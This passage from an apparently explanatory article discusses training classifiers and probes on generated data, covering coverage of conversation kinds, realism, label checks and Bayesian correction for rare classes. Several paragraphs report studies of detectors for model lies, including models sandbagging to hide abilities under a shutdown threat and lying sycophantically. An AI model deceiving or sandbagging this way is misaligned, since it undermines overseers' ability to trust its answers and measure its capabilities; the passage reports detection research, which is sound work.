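The second row gives the training set size beyond which doubling the set added at most 0.01 to AUROC. Two of the four instruction probes were still improving at 590 conversations, the largest size tested. The next two rows give the median AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others. For the last row, Checkervarty removed the tested kind from the training set and measured how much of the improvement from training remained.

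Instruction following is only slightly harder to learn than the other two properties when the generated training conversations are of the same kind as the test. About 11 such conversations gave half the possible improvement, against 7 for each of the other properties. However, the kinds of instruction following have less in common with each other than those of the other two properties. Refusing a harmless request and ignoring a newly supplied document are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe to recognise the first does little to help it recognise the second.

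Adding more conversations without specifying their kinds did little to solve this. When the prompt explained only what following an instruction means, 590 conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.71 across the four generators. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, AUROC fell from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590. When the prompt also listed the six kinds, the average with 590 conversations was 0.84. Checkervarty wrote that list knowing how the evaluation sets had been built, so a developer who has to guess what users will do should expect a smaller gain.

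The study also offers a way to plan the budget. The developer lists the *K* kinds of conversation that the classifier will meet, generates some of each, trains a probe on each kind and tests it on the others. If the AUROC of these tests is *T*, the mixed set needs roughly

1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as a single kind would. For real instruction data, with *K* = 6 and *T* = 0.59, the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. For generated data, with *T* = 0.80, it gives 3, although the measured figure was about 5. Probes transfer better between kinds of generated text than between kinds of real text, so a developer who measures transfer only on generated text may set the budget too low.

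Lie detection has a similar problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they learned from lies written for the model by someone else. They therefore collected lies that models generated themselves, by asking a question neutrally to record what the model believed, asking it again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on equal numbers of lies and truthful answers, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing.

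Training on the models' own lies was not enough to produce a general lie detector. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied. Combining more types in training did not help. Detectors trained on other types almost never detected sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, although a detector trained on one form of denied ability did detect another.

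However, the study balanced only the class totals, so missing coverage may not be the whole explanation. In its chess example, the lie follows a system prompt that threatens the model with shutdown if it plays too well, while the truthful answer follows a prompt without the threat. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the threat rather than the lie. The labels were also uncertain, because GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it checked them.

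Prompting a larger model may work better than adding training data. Hopkins and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. That figure is for Qwen's own answers, not Gemma's, so the comparison is not direct, but the result gives some support to Schwartz and Stanovsky's preference for using few training examples or none.

### Generated text that differs in every class

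Suppose the set covers every kind of message, with five scams and five genuine messages in each cell, but the generator makes every scam blatant and every genuine message polite. The classifier then learns to separate two exaggerated types, so it may do badly on subtle scams and rude customers even though the counts are balanced.

The clearest evidence comes from Checkervarty's comparison of generated and real training conversations of the same kind. Probes trained on real conversations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind, while those trained on generated ones levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 as more were added. Part of the advantage of real data may be artificial, because the real training conversations came from the same collections as the test conversations. In one collection, every reply that fails to follow the instruction is a templated refusal, which a probe could learn to recognise.

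One remedy was to have a language model study real conversations and write the generation prompts from them, which raised the AUROC at which probes levelled off by up to 0.23. Checkervarty also had language models write conversations designed to make the probe misclassify them, and added these to the training data. This raised the AUROC of instruction probes by 0.12 from their starting point, but they never outperformed probes trained on the best set made with ordinary prompts.

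Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, report a much wider gap between generated and real training data. They used GPT-5 nano to write 10,000 course reviews and trained BERT to identify which aspects of a course each review discusses, such as workload or exam fairness. Their program drew the aspects independently of the course, the student's circumstances and the writing style, which balances those factors on average.

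BERT was tested on two collections of real student comments, Herath and EduRABSA. The scores are micro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported aspects that are correct with the share of actual aspects that the classifier finds.

| Training data | Herath | EduRABSA |
|---|---|---|
| Generated reviews only | 0.402 | 0.448 |
| Real comments only | 0.767 | 0.751 |
| Generated reviews, then real comments | 0.784 | 0.753 |

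Differences between generated and real text can explain at most part of this gap. On generated reviews with the same nine aspects as Herath, BERT scored 0.409, almost the same as on the real comments. It had not learned the task well even on generated data, partly because many labels were wrong. When GPT-5.2 strictly checked a sample, it found 77 per cent of the requested aspects in the texts, and the requested sentiment for only 42 per cent.

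Aperstein and Apartsin isolated the effect of faithful labels by building two training sets with the same aspects, sentiments, lengths and levels of formality. The texts expressed their labels well in the first set and badly in the second. Training on the first set gave a score of 0.400 on Herath, compared with 0.338 for the second. Checking each text against its label, as was done for the scam set, is therefore worthwhile even when the counts are exact.

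The texts also differed in length, which a label check would not catch. The generated reviews averaged 117 words, while half the Herath comments had 20 words or fewer. If the generated reviews are equally long for every class, length isn't a shortcut, but the classifier still isn't trained on short comments. The developer can measure length and similar properties in a sample of real text and use the measurements as targets for every class.

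Training on generated reviews first and real comments afterwards removed the gap, but the improvement over real comments alone was within the margin of error. The Herath version also used about 2,000 real comments, so it does not show how well the method works when real data are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe is more encouraging on that point, since it improved noticeably after further training on just 32 real examples.

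Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found an even more lopsided result for probes that predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. They trained each probe on one dataset, tested it on others, and compared it with a baseline that always guesses the test dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat this baseline in 29 of 44 tests, and those trained on synthetic datasets beat it in 2 of 28. Of those 28 tests, 22 were on natural-language data, and the probes beat the baseline in none of them.

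"Synthetic" here means only that the prompts in both synthetic datasets ask the model to count up or down, so a number in the prompt fixes the length of the answer. A probe can learn any feature linked to that number. The natural-language datasets contain mathematics problems and other questions, whose answers vary in length for many reasons. The same models wrote the answers for both kinds of dataset, so the result is better evidence of poor coverage than of unrealistic text.

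The counting datasets were also small, with 301 training examples each. Size is probably not the main reason for the failures, because a Llama probe trained on the smallest natural-language dataset, which had only 800 examples, beat the baseline on three of the four other datasets. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that more varied data force a probe to find a feature that works across many kinds of prompt.

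### When one class is rare in use

A counterbalanced set usually has equal numbers of scams and genuine messages, but scams may make up only 1 per cent of the messages people receive. The scores of a classifier trained on this set will then greatly overstate the probability of a scam, even if it has learned the right features.

Bayes' theorem gives the correction. At equal class shares, the odds of a scam before reading the message are 1 to 1. A score of 0.90 means that they are 9 to 1 afterwards, so the text has multiplied the odds by 9. In use, the odds before reading are 1 to 99, and the same text raises them to 9 to 99. The probability of a scam is therefore 9 / (9 + 99) = 0.083, or about 8 per cent. For any score *s* learned at equal class shares, and a share π of scams in use,

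corrected probability = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*))

| Score learned at equal class shares | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when 1 per cent are scams | 1% | 8% | 50% | 91% |

Counting messages gives the same result. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine messages. Among 10,000 messages with 100 scams, it catches 90 scams and wrongly flags 990 genuine messages, so only 8 per cent of the flagged messages are scams. This problem does not show up in AUROC, because applying the same correction to every message leaves their ranking unchanged.

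The formula assumes that the original scores were accurate probabilities and that scams and genuine messages look the same in use as in training. If the generator made its scams too blatant, a score of 0.90 on a real message may not correspond to odds of 9 to 1. Before applying the formula, the developer should compare the scores with the labels on a sample of real messages and adjust the scores, accounting for the share of scams in that sample.

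The developer also has to estimate the share of scams in use from real data. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten scams, give or take three. A score of 0.90 would become a 6 per cent probability if the estimate were 0.7 per cent, and 11 per cent if it were 1.3 per cent. The developer should repeat the estimate from time to time, but a change in the share requires only a new value of π, not a new classifier.

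A single assumed share of lies may not suit every situation. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, models lied in over 76 per cent of cases in the sandbagging settings, but in less than about 32 per cent of cases in the settings resembling sycophancy. If a detector trained on equal shares of lies and honest answers gave an answer a score of 0.90, the probability of a lie, corrected for these rates, would be at least 97 per cent in the sandbagging settings and at most 81 per cent in those resembling sycophancy.

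Adjusting scores with a separate scam share for each language can bring the nuisance factor back into the decision. If 4 per cent of Spanish messages and 0.5 per cent of English ones are scams, a score of 0.90 means a 27 per cent probability of a scam in Spanish and 4 per cent in English. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, the classifier would flag the Spanish message but not the English one, although the two texts provide equally strong evidence of a scam. Unlike a shortcut inside the classifier, these shares are explicit numbers that the developer can inspect, update or leave out. The developer has to decide whether catching more scams justifies treating the two groups of senders differently.
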